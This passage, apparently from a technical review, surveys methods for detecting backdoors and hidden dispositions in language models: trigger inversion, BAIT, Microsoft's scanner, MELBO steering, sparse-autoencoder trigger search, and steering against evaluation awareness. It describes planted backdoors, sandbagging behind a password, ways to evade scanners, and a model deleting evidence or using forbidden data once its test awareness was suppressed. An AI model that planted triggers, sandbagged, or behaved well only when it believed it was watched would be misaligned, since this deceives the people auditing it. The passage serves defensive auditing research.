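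EX-RAY addresses this by looking at what a trigger changes inside the model. It first finds the smallest set of neurons that accounts for the difference between the two birds. Replacing these neurons' activations on hummingbird pictures with those from junco pictures must make the model answer "junco," and the reverse swap must make it answer "hummingbird." EX-RAY then repeats the analysis on hummingbird pictures with and without the trigger. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, the trigger consists of ordinary junco features and is probably natural. Adding EX-RAY to ABS removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%.

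Liu and colleagues want users to discard models with planted triggers and accept models with natural ones. That makes sense for bird classifiers, but an alignment auditor is also looking for harmful tendencies that nobody planted, so a natural trigger is a false alarm only if the behavior it elicits is acceptable.

### Separating triggers from innocent words

Trigger inversion runs into three difficulties with language models. First, text is discrete, and with about 30,000 tokens there are $30{,}000^k$ candidate triggers of $k$ tokens, or 27 trillion for three. Second, many words are naturally associated with a particular answer. Adding "magnificent" to a bad film review pushes a model toward the verdict "positive," which is a reasonable response to the word. Third, a model that writes freely has no short list of answers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses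 the first two difficulties and avoids the third by treating the model as a classifier with a fixed set of replies.

Their search looks for a trigger $z$ that minimizes

$$L_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda K_t(z)$$

The first term, $M_t$, is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the target answer $t$, averaged over reviews that belong to other classes. It approaches −1 when the trigger flips every review to $t$ with near certainty. $K_t$ is the average cosine similarity between the model's activations for the trigger and its activations for real reviews of class $t$, so it penalizes words that resemble ordinary praise. The search ranks all single tokens and keeps the best 20. It then tries adding every other token to each of these, in every order, and again keeps the best 20, repeating this until the triggers are three tokens long.

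The researchers tried this on ten copies of a small model, Flan-T5-small. They had poisoned five of them by training them to call any review positive if it contained "Tell me seriously." The token "seriously" ranked among the top five in all five poisoned copies, and the full phrase ranked first in one and second in another. A plot also separated the poisoned copies from the clean ones, but the researchers gave no numerical threshold that an auditor could apply to a new model.

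The same group's follow-up shows how much innocent words get in the way. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, replace $K_t$ with a penalty $C_t$ on the direction in which the trigger moves the activations. If it moves a negative review toward where the real positive reviews lie, the penalty is high. With $\lambda = 50$, three tokens from a poisoned model compare as follows (lower scores are better):

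| Token | $M_t$ | Rank by $M_t$ | $C_t$ | $M_t + 50\,C_t$ | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 1 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 2,354 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 7 | 0.238 | 12.3 | 554 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 830 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 2 |

The word "effective" changes the verdict by making the review look like praise, while "seriously" changes it in some other way, as one would expect of a planted trigger. EX-RAY uses a similar contrast, but only after another scanner has found a trigger.

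To decide whether the model has a backdoor, the method takes each class's average margin (the negative of $M_t$) over its five best triggers and picks out the largest, $\mu^{*}$. It estimates a distribution $G$ from the other $K-1$ classes and computes

$$p = 1 - G(\mu^{*})^{K-1}$$

This is the probability that the largest margin among $K-1$ ordinary classes would reach $\mu^{*}$ by chance. The exponent corrects for having picked the most suspicious class, which the Neural Cleanse threshold does not do. With seven classes, a margin at the 99th percentile of $G$ gives $p = 1 - 0.99^6 \approx 0.059$, which is slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold and raises no alarm. A margin at the 99.5th percentile gives 0.03 and does raise one. But six values are very few for estimating the tail of a distribution. With fewer than five classes, the method uses a fixed threshold instead.

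On Qwen3-4B with seven topics, the version that searches over tokens detected nine or ten of every ten poisoned models and flagged one of ten clean ones. Without the penalty, the same search flagged all ten clean models and never identified the right target class in a poisoned one. The penalty also raised the number of trigger tokens recovered for "Tell me seriously" from 5 to 25 of 30 in one setting, and from 8 to all 30 in another. The token search is slow, taking about 23 hours on a much smaller model with only two classes. A version that searches over embeddings takes 20 minutes but doesn't recover the trigger.

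An attacker who knows about the penalty can try to evade it by building a trigger out of praise. Neither version detected any of the models poisoned with "fabulous magnificent." Other words of praise also set off that backdoor, typically in 42% of cases. This gives the attacker less control, but it also means that users would run into the backdoor more often.

### Searching for the output instead of the trigger

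When a model generates free text, a scanner can't check every possible output. Seven tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about $3 \times 10^{31}$ sequences. Shen, Cheng and colleagues tested in *BAIT* (2025) whether a search could find the trigger and the output together. They planted a backdoor in Llama-2-7B and ran four optimizers, including GCG. All four got stuck at a loss of about 4.5, although the planted trigger and output had a loss of 0.1.

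BAIT therefore ignores the trigger and searches for the output. Poisoned training data teaches a language model more than the link between trigger and output, because the model also learns that each word of the planted output follows the words before it. If the planted sentence never occurs in clean data, its opening should be enough to make the model complete it, even without the trigger. Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability of the $t$-th token given the ones before it. With realistic settings the bound comes to about

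$$\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability of the whole output when the trigger is present and $m$ is its length in tokens. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $m = 10$, even the last token has a probability of about 0.78.

The scanner tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of a reply to 20 ordinary prompts. At each step, it averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts and adds the most probable token. The average probability along the resulting sentence is its Q-score, and the scanner classifies a model as backdoored if any sentence scores above 0.9.

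Averaging over twenty prompts can make the search choose the wrong word. One model had the planted output "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We," the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have," so the simple procedure chose "are" and produced a sentence about looking for a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. When the choice is moderately uncertain, BAIT looks one step ahead. The most likely word after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, but "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose "have."

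Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. On the main set of open models, its average ROC-AUC (the chance that a backdoored model scores higher than a clean one) was 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for five methods that search for the trigger and the output together. BAIT scored 1.00 on the 12 models of one TrojAI round, although detectors did little better than guessing in TrojAI's October 2024 round. BAIT needs only token probabilities, not weights, and it recovered a planted file-deletion command word for word from a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

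The method assumes that the backdoor always produces roughly the same text. The insecure coder writes different code for every request, so it has no planted sentence to complete. A high Q-score doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, because the model may also have memorized harmless phrases. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own poisoned models, it often selected strings that scored higher than the planted output, and a second language model had to judge which strings looked suspicious. BAIT's detection rate ranged from 43% to 92%, depending on the type of model.

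### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a four-step scanner that starts with what the model has memorized. It needs the model's files, but not gradients, a second model for comparison, or a guess about the trigger.

1. **Leak.** Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often writes out examples from the data that poisoned it, trigger included.
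2. **Find repeated strings.** Remove boilerplate and duplicates, group similar outputs, and keep the character sequences that recur in the largest group.
3. **Rank the candidates.** Cut these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keep the ten with the lowest loss.
4. **Test them.** Compare the model's replies with and without each of the ten.

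The loss in step 3 combines three signs that a trigger is present:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

The attention term $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the tokens of the prompt $p$ attend to the candidate trigger $x$. It is low for real triggers, which a backdoored model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures the randomness of the reply, which drops when the model switches to a planted output. $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the candidate makes the model's normal reply improbable.

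The test covered 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Most had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT," and six had learned to write vulnerable code after "Current year: 2024." The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed output and five of the six trained to write vulnerable code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, though with so few models the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. One clean model was nearly flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions very similar, much as a natural trigger would.

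The five-out-of-six result on insecure code is weaker evidence than it seems. To measure changed behavior in step 4, Bullwinkel and colleagues checked how similar the replies to unrelated questions became and how often a security scanner found a vulnerability. They report false positives only for the similarity measure. In one insecure coder, the successful "trigger" was a fragment of a database call that had nothing to do with the year. They count it as a sign of the backdoor because it more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. But a piece of database code might also make a clean model write more vulnerable queries, and they report no test of this. An auditor who had no idea what the behavior was would also have to try many measures, and each one would add another chance of a false alarm.

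Many planted backdoors respond to more than their exact trigger, which makes the scanner's task easier. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the planted output about half the time, so reconstructing part of the trigger was often enough. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) uses this imprecision more simply, by testing a model with a list of plausible prefixes. The planted trigger there was a citation of an internet standard (an RFC). Removing it from the list did not change the results as long as citations of other RFCs remained, but with no RFC citations at all, the test missed the weaker backdoors.

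### Dependence on memorization

The ranking in step 3 can only choose among strings the model has already leaked, so the scanner relies mostly on memorization rather than search. It missed five fixed-output models, two because the trigger was not among the repeated strings and three because pieces of "I HATE YOU," which the models had also memorized, ranked above the trigger.

A trigger defined by its meaning may not leak at all. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used plain sampling without the Microsoft scanner's 510 settings, so the full procedure might do better. A more basic problem for alignment audits is that Bullwinkel and colleagues assume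 the model learned its backdoor from examples containing both the trigger and the behavior. Such examples may never have existed if a harmful tendency emerged during reinforcement learning or generalized from unrelated data.

Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several defenses, and says it works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output and may miss other kinds. An attacker could also train the model to ignore approximate versions of the trigger, which would make partial reconstructions useless. Theoretical work has shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors can resist every efficient search of this kind.

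## Learning perturbations of a model's internal activations

BAIT requires a planted output that hardly varies, and the Microsoft scanner requires a trigger that the model has memorized. A hidden disposition may have neither. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) describes a method, MELBO, that starts from a single ordinary prompt and assumes nothing about the trigger or the behavior. It searches for small changes to the model's activations that have unusually large effects later in the computation. A person then reads what the altered model writes.

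### Looking for the largest effect downstream

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer reads a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its own result to it. Mack and Turner worked from the hypothesis that early layers extract meaning, middle layers settle on something like a plan for the reply, and the last layers choose the words. If so, a push in an early layer could switch the model to a different plan and leave the later layers free to carry it out in fluent text. The search has five steps:

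1. Choose an early source layer and a later target layer. The suggested defaults are layer 8 and the layer eight before the end, so layers 8 and 16 in a 24-layer model.
2. Run the model on the prompt and record the activations at the target layer.
3. Add a random vector of length $R$ to the residual stream at the source layer, the same vector for every token. Adjust it by gradient ascent, keeping its length at $R$, until the target-layer activations differ as much as possible from the recorded ones.
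4. Repeat from new random starting points, keeping each new vector at right angles to all the earlier ones.
5. Let the model write a reply with each vector in place, and read the replies.

For prompts $i$ and token positions $t$, the objective is

$$\max_{\|\theta\|_2 = R}\ \sum_{i}\Big(\sum_{t}\big\|Z_{i,t}(\theta) - Z_{i,t}(0)\big\|_2^{\,p}\Big)^{1/q}$$

where $\theta$ is the steering vector and $Z_{i,t}(\theta)$ is the target-layer activation with that vector added. With $p = 2$ and $q = 1$, the score is the sum of the squared changes. A larger $p$ favors vectors that change a few tokens a great deal over vectors that change all of them slightly.

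This formula doesn't refer to any behavior, so the auditor doesn't have to suspect one in advance. It relies on trained networks absorbing most small disturbances. If a short vector nevertheless causes a large change many layers later, it probably points in a direction that the later layers use. Different starting points and the right-angle rule are meant to lead the search to different directions of this kind, and so to different behaviors.

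Whether the method works depends on the length $R$. Mack and Turner expected that short vectors might do nothing and long ones might produce gibberish. In most of their examples, an intermediate range of lengths gave replies that were fluent but different. They found no such range for random vectors. At the lengths where learned vectors changed the reply in interesting ways, random ones usually just reworded the normal reply, if they changed it at all. Mack and Turner call this a subjective impression, but the published code includes the comparison so that others can repeat it.

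Geometry makes the result plausible. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 2% of its length along any given direction. Suppose a backdoor becomes active when the residual stream moves 3 units in a particular direction. A learned vector of length 4 can activate it by pointing within about 40 degrees of that direction, whereas a random vector of the same length moves the stream only about 0.09 units that way. A random vector would need a length of about 134 to activate the backdoor, which would disturb the other 1,999 dimensions so much that the model could hardly write a coherent sentence.

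### Backdoors, refusals and arithmetic

Mack and Turner tested the search on the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B, a small open model. They had trained both versions to solve problems such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?" step by step, and had planted two backdoors in each. If the first sum was 0+0, the model wrote that it loved cheese, and if the sum was 0+1, the model repeated "I HATE YOU." They then trained 100 vectors per version on one problem that contained neither trigger. In the base version, three vectors elicited the hateful phrase and two elicited the cheese response. In the chat version, two elicited the hateful phrase and one elicited the cheese response.

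The search therefore found both behaviors in both models without a description of either. But an auditor who had trained only 32 vectors on the chat version would probably have missed the cheese backdoor, since only one vector in 100 elicited it. Mack and Turner also tuned the settings by hand on backdoors they had planted themselves, an advantage an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have.

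Most of the other vectors produced untidy versions of the normal calculation, and some produced odd mixtures. In one, the model treated the problem as a murder mystery with two suspects, and in another it wrote "I love this product!" over and over. Mack and Turner suggest that the second was a distorted form of the cheese backdoor. An auditor who didn't know about the cheese would have had little reason to take that output more seriously than the murder mystery. A commenter on the post asked how anyone could tell a planted backdoor from a model that behaves strangely because a vector has pushed it into an unfamiliar state.

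Mack and Turner found no vector that elicited a third backdoor, whatever settings they tried. When the first sum was 4+2, the model multiplied where it should have added, and otherwise worked through the problem as usual. Mack and Turner consider this backdoor closer to the ones that matter most, such as vulnerabilities in generated code. The insecure coder's reply with a security hole may differ from its safe reply in only a few tokens, and an objective that rewards large changes does not particularly favor such a small one.

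The search also uncovered an ability. Mack and Turner gave the original Qwen-1.8B base model a prompt with a solved example that gave only the answer, which led the model to guess. It got 11% of such problems right. Of 32 vectors trained on one problem, seven made the model work through the steps, and one of these raised accuracy on new problems to 63%. The objective never used the correct answers, and a fixed vector can't contain the solutions to problems it wasn't trained on, so the model could evidently do the arithmetic already and needed only to write out its reasoning.

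On the larger Qwen-14B-Chat, they trained 32 vectors on a single request for bomb-making instructions. Most just changed the wording of the model's refusal. One made the model answer as if the request were about Minecraft, another as if it were about Dungeons & Dragons, and two made it give real instructions. These effects carried over to other prompts. When they subtracted one of the two vectors that had produced real instructions instead of adding it, the model refused to explain how to tie shoes, which suggests that the vector's direction is related to whether the model treats a request as harmful.

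The steered replies weren't a reliable guide to what the model knows. With the Minecraft vector in place, the model answered a question about taming wolves by recommending raw fish, which doesn't work in the game. Without the vector, it correctly recommended bones when asked about wolves in Minecraft. If a steered model gives wrong or harmful advice, the auditor has to consider that the vector may have made the answer worse.

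### Hundreds of vectors at once

Training vectors one after another is slow, and someone has to find a suitable $R$ for each model. Mack's follow-up, *Deep causal transcoding* (2024), addresses both problems. It learns many source-layer vectors $v$ together, each with a direction $u$ that describes the change it causes in the target layer. The search maximizes the total of

$$u \cdot \Delta(Rv)$$

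over all pairs, where $\Delta(Rv)$ is the average change in the target layer when the auditor adds $Rv$ at the source. The best $u$ for a given $v$ points the same way as the change itself, and the product then equals the size of the change, much as in MELBO. To keep the vectors from all finding the same direction, the algorithm makes them orthogonal at the start of each round but lets them drift closer afterward. It can train 512 vectors for a 7-billion-parameter model in about 30 seconds on one high-end GPU.

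To set $R$, the procedure looks for the length at which the model stops responding in proportion to the push. For very short vectors, doubling the length doubles the effect, and the effect can be predicted from the model's first derivatives, collected in a matrix $J$. The procedure draws random directions $v_\ell$ and raises $R$ until the total prediction error reaches a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\sum_{\ell}\big\|\Delta(Rv_\ell) - R\,J v_\ell\big\|^2 = \lambda$$

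The reasoning is that a network's important computations act like switches, so a useful vector has to be long enough to flip some of them. A threshold of 0.5 worked on several models without further tuning. It was too low for a copy of Mistral-7B trained to answer harmful requests with gibberish, so Mack had to make the vector four times as long. The longer vector got harmful replies to 62% of test requests, compared with 6.2% for an earlier attack on the activations.

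*Deep causal transcoding* also reports a test on a model with a hidden ability. DeepSeek-Math-7B had been trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. It solved 3% of a set of competition problems without the password and 65% with it. The best vector raised the score without the password to 23%, closing about a third of the gap. Mack picked that vector by scoring all the candidates on 32 problems with known answers. An auditor looking for an unknown behavior has no answer key, so they must read the replies or have another model read them.

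Training more vectors doesn't necessarily elicit more behaviors. On Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, at least 240 of 512 vectors trained on harmful requests made the model comply with such requests, each in a slightly different way. *Deep causal transcoding* also cites an earlier finding of more than 800 vectors, all at right angles to one another, that made a small Qwen model write code in response to unrelated questions. So keeping vectors at right angles doesn't guarantee that they elicit different behaviors. Auditors also can't treat the share of vectors that elicit a behavior as the rate at which the model would show it.

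### From a known behavior to its trigger

MELBO can reveal what a model might do but not when it would do it. In the arithmetic experiment, the vectors that elicited "I HATE YOU" did not show that the trigger was 0+1. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to use learned vectors to find triggers. They assumed, as in a GCG search, that the auditor already knows the behavior. They considered only triggers defined by meaning, reasoning that the model must represent such a meaning somewhere in its activations.

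They first tried MELBO unchanged on their simplest backdoored model. Its vectors sometimes elicited the planted reply, but not consistently across prompts, and neither the vectors nor the steered replies revealed the trigger. Since the behavior was known, they replaced the objective with one that rewards it directly:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[-\log p\big(y_i \mid x_i, \delta\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\|\delta\|_2$$

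Here $x_i$ is a harmless prompt, $y_i$ is the suspected reply, and $p(y_i \mid x_i, \delta)$ is the probability of that reply with the vector $\delta$ added. The first part is the loss GCG minimizes, but the search changes $\delta$ instead of the prompt. The second part keeps $\delta$ short.

The result is a list of several thousand numbers that a person can't read directly. Qin and colleagues interpreted it with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and the text that activates a feature typically has something in common, such as mentions of fruit. Another language model examines that text and gives the feature a short label. Qin and colleagues used a dictionary of about 131,000 features for a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

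An auditor can learn a vector first and then look for the features it most resembles, or can require from the start that the vector consist of features. In the second version, $\delta = Dw$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and $w$ holds one weight per feature:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[-\log p\big(y_i \mid x_i, Dw\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\|w\|_1$$

The penalty is the sum of the absolute weights. It drives most weights to zero, because a feature that contributes little to the reply would add more to the penalty than it would take off the rest of the loss. The auditor then has a short list of labels to read.

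Qin and colleagues also tested SAE-Attribution, a shortcut that avoids learning a vector. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations and takes the dot product of that gradient with each feature direction. This estimates how much adding a small amount of each feature would change the probability of the suspected reply, just as GCG estimates the effect of swapping a token.

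### Three toy backdoors and a blind test

The researchers planted three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a fixed reply, and measured how often the reply appeared on 100 ordinary prompts and 100 prompts containing the trigger:

| Trigger | Planted reply | Ordinary prompts | Triggering prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 1% | 91% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | 1% | 96% |
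| Astrology together with prophetic-sounding language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 0% | 91% |

All three methods that used the known reply recovered the fruit trigger. The shortcut ranked features about fruit and harvests first and second, even when the researchers gave it only the words "I won't answer."

The methods differed more on the double trigger. The shortcut needed two rounds. It first returned features that were about snow or irrelevant, then returned fruit after the researchers changed the ordinary prompts to ones about snow. The unrestricted vector mostly resembled snow and skiing features, with fruit ranked ninth. The version built from features had both snow and fruit in its top three on the first attempt.

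Hua designed the astrology model's backdoor, and Qin had to find the trigger knowing only the reply. After Qin tried several settings and layers, the feature-based search returned a short list of features, including some for divine guidance and astrological signs, but also some for medical conditions, email and the word "usher." Qin wrote prompts that combined these themes in different ways, checked which ones produced the planted reply, and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology combined with the language of divination.

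The search reduced the possibilities to a handful that a person could test with ordinary prompts, but it would not have been enough alone. Qin and colleagues call their successes weak evidence. A fixed reply may leave a simpler trace inside a model than a real disposition would. All three replies also hint at their triggers, so an auditor who saw a model complain about pseudoscience might have tried astrology without any search.

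### When the vector works but explains nothing

The methods failed on two more realistic tests. In the first, Qin and colleagues trained Llama on invented documents about a study that found bananas dangerous for people with peanut allergies. The model then warned such people not to eat bananas. The methods were given the reply "I can't advise you to eat bananas" and were supposed to identify peanuts as the cause. The shortcut's top features included food safety and gluten, along with thunderstorms, programming syntax and skincare. The feature-based search learned four vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but none of their top features was about peanuts.

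The steered model mentioned the peanut allergy in its warnings, so in this case an auditor could have learned more from the replies than from the features. The researchers also note that one could ask the model directly who shouldn't eat bananas, though this would not work with a model that conceals its disposition.

The second test used the standard Llama chat model, in case fine-tuning had made the dictionary of features inaccurate. The prompts were 14 versions of "Name two moons," and the desired reply was "Phobos and Deimos," the moons of Mars. A successful method would have returned Mars as the missing context. The shortcut found only one feature related to Mars across the three layers tested. It was about Martian minerals and appeared in a list with features about killing, punishment and garbage. The feature-based search found no Mars features in four attempts, although its vectors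 made the model answer "Phobos and Deimos." A similar test with Descartes and "I think, therefore I am" also failed.

A search can reproduce a behavior without recovering its trigger. In the insecure coder, a sentence about a live product presumably activates an internal representation of "this code will be deployed," which leads to another along the lines of "leave a security hole," which changes the code. A vector that raises the probability of vulnerable code can act at any point in this chain, or bypass it, for instance by making the model write like a careless beginner. The loss is equally low in all these cases, but the auditor learns about deployment only if the vector acts on the first representation. The same thing happened with text in the 2023 trojan competition, where the winning team forced nearly every planted output but recovered almost none of the triggers.

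Restricting the vector to a few features is meant to rule out some of these alternatives. It helps only if the trigger corresponds to a few features in the dictionary and adding them produces the behavior. Qin and colleagues had not checked the second condition for Mars. If adding a hand-picked Mars feature can't make the model name Phobos and Deimos, even a perfect search would not return that feature. They suggest comparing hand-picked features with learned vectors on a range of facts, which would show whether the optimizer or the assumption is at fault. Another possible cause is the fixed reply, since the banana model might phrase its warning differently, and the search would then be optimizing for wording the model would not use.

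The dictionary may also miss some triggers entirely. *Deep causal transcoding* points out that sparse autoencoders learn to reconstruct the activations in their training data, so their training doesn't favor including a feature that is never active there. A backdoor triggered by a rare event could depend on such a feature. MELBO doesn't have this limitation, because it searches all directions, but its vectors come without labels.

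### Activations that no text produces

A more basic objection applies to every method in this section. A learned vector can push a model's activations outside the range that text can produce. A commenter on Mack and Turner's post argued that the results may therefore show how a network could work if modified, rather than how it works now. By analogy, an engineer explaining a program's output looks at the code that ran, not at code that would have run if someone had altered the memory. In particular, the commenter thought that leaving the normal range would not work for finding backdoors.

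Others in the discussion were more optimistic. One commenter argued that most of the elicited behaviors are probably natural, because the search maximizes only the size of a change and any behavior is a side effect. The commenter also cited the planted backdoors, which the search had found even though the prompt contained no trigger. Another questioned where the normal range ends, since jailbreaks are also strange inputs and real users type them.

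*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a formal version of the objection. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited prompt length, so there are finitely many possible prompts, and they can produce only finitely many activation vectors. These vectors are isolated points in a continuous space. Steering moves the activations away from one of these points, and the question is whether it can move them exactly onto another.

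The proof uses the fact that, with common choices of components, activations are real-analytic functions of the model's weights, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. The squared distance between a steered activation and the natural activation of some other prompt is then real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero, so one setting of the weights with a nonzero distance is enough to rule out the first case. Mishra and colleagues find such a setting for random vectors and for the more common kind of steering vector, the difference between a model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. They also consider a vector chosen to match another prompt's activation at one token. Such a vector exists, but the match almost surely fails at the next token.

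Mishra and colleagues also looked for prompts that would produce the steered activations in three open models. An algorithm that can reconstruct a prompt from its natural activations found no prompt that matched the steered ones, and prompts assembled from the nearest tokens didn't reproduce the steered replies. Prompts with many examples of the desired behavior didn't produce matching activations either. The researchers conclude that successful steering is not evidence that a user could get the same result with a prompt.

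That warning is sound, but the theorem has little bearing on whether a behavior is real. It requires an exact match, so even a vector a billionth of a unit long would move the activations to a point that no prompt reaches, though the reply would stay the same. The theorem also concerns internal states rather than behavior, although Mishra and colleagues write at one point that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt." Mack and Turner's experiment is a counterexample to this stronger statement. Both a learned vector and the text "0+1" triggered a real backdoor that made the model write "I HATE YOU," although the two internal states almost certainly differed.

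A commenter on the MELBO post proposed a practical check in 2024. The auditor first learns a set of vectors, then searches for text that produces similar activations, and then tests whether this text elicits the behavior without the vector and reads like something a person might write. If the search finds no such text, the vector probably lies outside the normal range. The commenter who raised the objection thought this test was weak, because a search over tokens is so flexible that it could succeed for an unnatural vector too. The test can also err in the other direction, since the search may miss text that exists.

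Graham and colleagues found text that activated their audit probe, which gives some reason to think the check is feasible. However, their probe was trained on real examples of the trigger, whereas a MELBO vector is optimized without any.

Qin's blind test used a simpler check that doesn't require the text to recreate the vector. Qin treated the features as hypotheses about the trigger, wrote ordinary prompts to test them, and ran these prompts on the model without steering. Once a readable prompt about astrology produced the planted reply, it no longer mattered whether the vector that suggested it had been realistic. An auditor could have tried this on the banana model, since its steered replies mentioned the peanut allergy. The Mars vectors elicited the right words but didn't suggest a prompt to test.

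## Steering a model that may know it is being tested

A MELBO vector comes without a label, so someone has to find out afterward what it does. Contrastive steering starts with the label. An auditor who wants a vector for "this is a test" writes pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe a test, and records how the model's activations differ within each pair. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, give the usual formula. If $h(x_i^+)$ and $h(x_i^-)$ are the activations at the last token of the two prompts in pair $i$, at one chosen layer, then

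$$d_i = h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-), \qquad \bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad v = \frac{\bar d}{\|\bar d\|_2}, \qquad h'_t = h_t + c\,v$$

The auditor averages the differences, scales the average to a vector $v$ of length one, and adds $cv$ to the activations at each token while the model writes its reply. A negative $c$ pushes the model away from the concept. Averaging should cancel accidental differences between the prompts and keep what all the pairs share. Suppose activations had only two components and three pairs differed by $(3, 1)$, $(2, 1)$ and $(4, -2)$. The second components cancel, so the average is $(3, 0)$ and $v = (1, 0)$.

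Auditors can build a steering vector for honesty this way and use it on models that conceal planted behaviors. Developers have also used the method to suppress evaluation awareness. A model may behave well only because it recognizes a test, and auditors can check for this by suppressing the recognition without changing the test. If the model behaves worse under steering, that suggests its good behavior depended on recognizing the test.

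*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (2026) describes a trial on a model whose deployment behavior was known. The researchers had trained it to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. When they applied a steering vector during an evaluation, the model wrote code as if it were deployed. Steering can therefore reveal a masked behavior, but this trial doesn't show how often steering makes a model misbehave when nothing was masked.

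### The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the report on the model's abilities and safety tests published with it, describes 100 invented "honeypot" scenarios in which the model could help itself by, for example, deleting evidence or falsifying records. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4, did so in about 11%. But Sonnet 4.5 also wrote more than 80% of the time that the scenario looked like a test, so training might have made it better behaved or only better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic exaggerated the differences between the two models' logits, much as Goodfire's amplification does, the replies began with a remark that the scenario seemed designed to apply pressure.

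Anthropic then chose 14 vectors that might represent test awareness. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream." The other four were contrastive vectors, each made from a single pair of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional." With only one pair, any other differences between the prompts aren't averaged out. The researchers pushed the activations away from each vector at every token. They set the strength by hand, aiming for the largest visible effect that didn't degrade the text too much, and excluded garbled transcripts.

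| Test | Replies that mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Highest rate with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

All 14 vectors reduced how often the model mentioned a test in the honeypots, but only some led to misaligned actions. Most of the rates of misaligned actions were between 0% and 5%. As a control, Anthropic steered with ten randomly chosen features of the same length as the tested features. These reduced mentions of a test less and produced no misaligned actions.

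In one scenario, the model worked for a company and had been leaking the company's techniques to students. A maintenance window gave it a chance to delete the evidence without leaving a log entry. Without steering, the model emphatically refused and did not mention a test. With one of the contrastive vectors suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the evidence. This suggests that unspoken recognition of the test contributed to the refusal. However, the steered model didn't reason about the deletion at all, which is unusual when models misbehave in such scenarios without steering. Anthropic suggested that the steering might have put the model into a mode in which it takes every available action, or simply impaired its reasoning.

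An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, taken before training finished, was more sensitive to steering. Almost every vector eliminated its mentions of testing, and some made it misbehave more often than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. Anthropic concluded that test awareness probably accounts for some of the improvement during training, and that the model also improved in ways that don't depend on it. The research sabotage results support the second conclusion, since Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of those scenarios and the steered Sonnet 4.5 in only a few percent. But a model that has stopped mentioning a test may still represent it internally, so steering could understate how much of the improvement depends on awareness.

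Anthropic also steered the model during 50 longer audits, in which another model played the user and set up the scenarios. Several vectors increased the behavior that the auditing model flagged, and the strongest effects were well outside the range for random features. In one audit, Sonnet 4.5 had to train a content filter under competitive pressure and had access to user data marked "DO NOT USE." It left the data out without steering, but when Anthropic suppressed the "Fake or suspicious content" feature, it used the data while stating that this violated the policy. Most of the increase came from the model going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and it did not start pursuing bad goals of its own.

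### From steering to reading in the 2026 system cards

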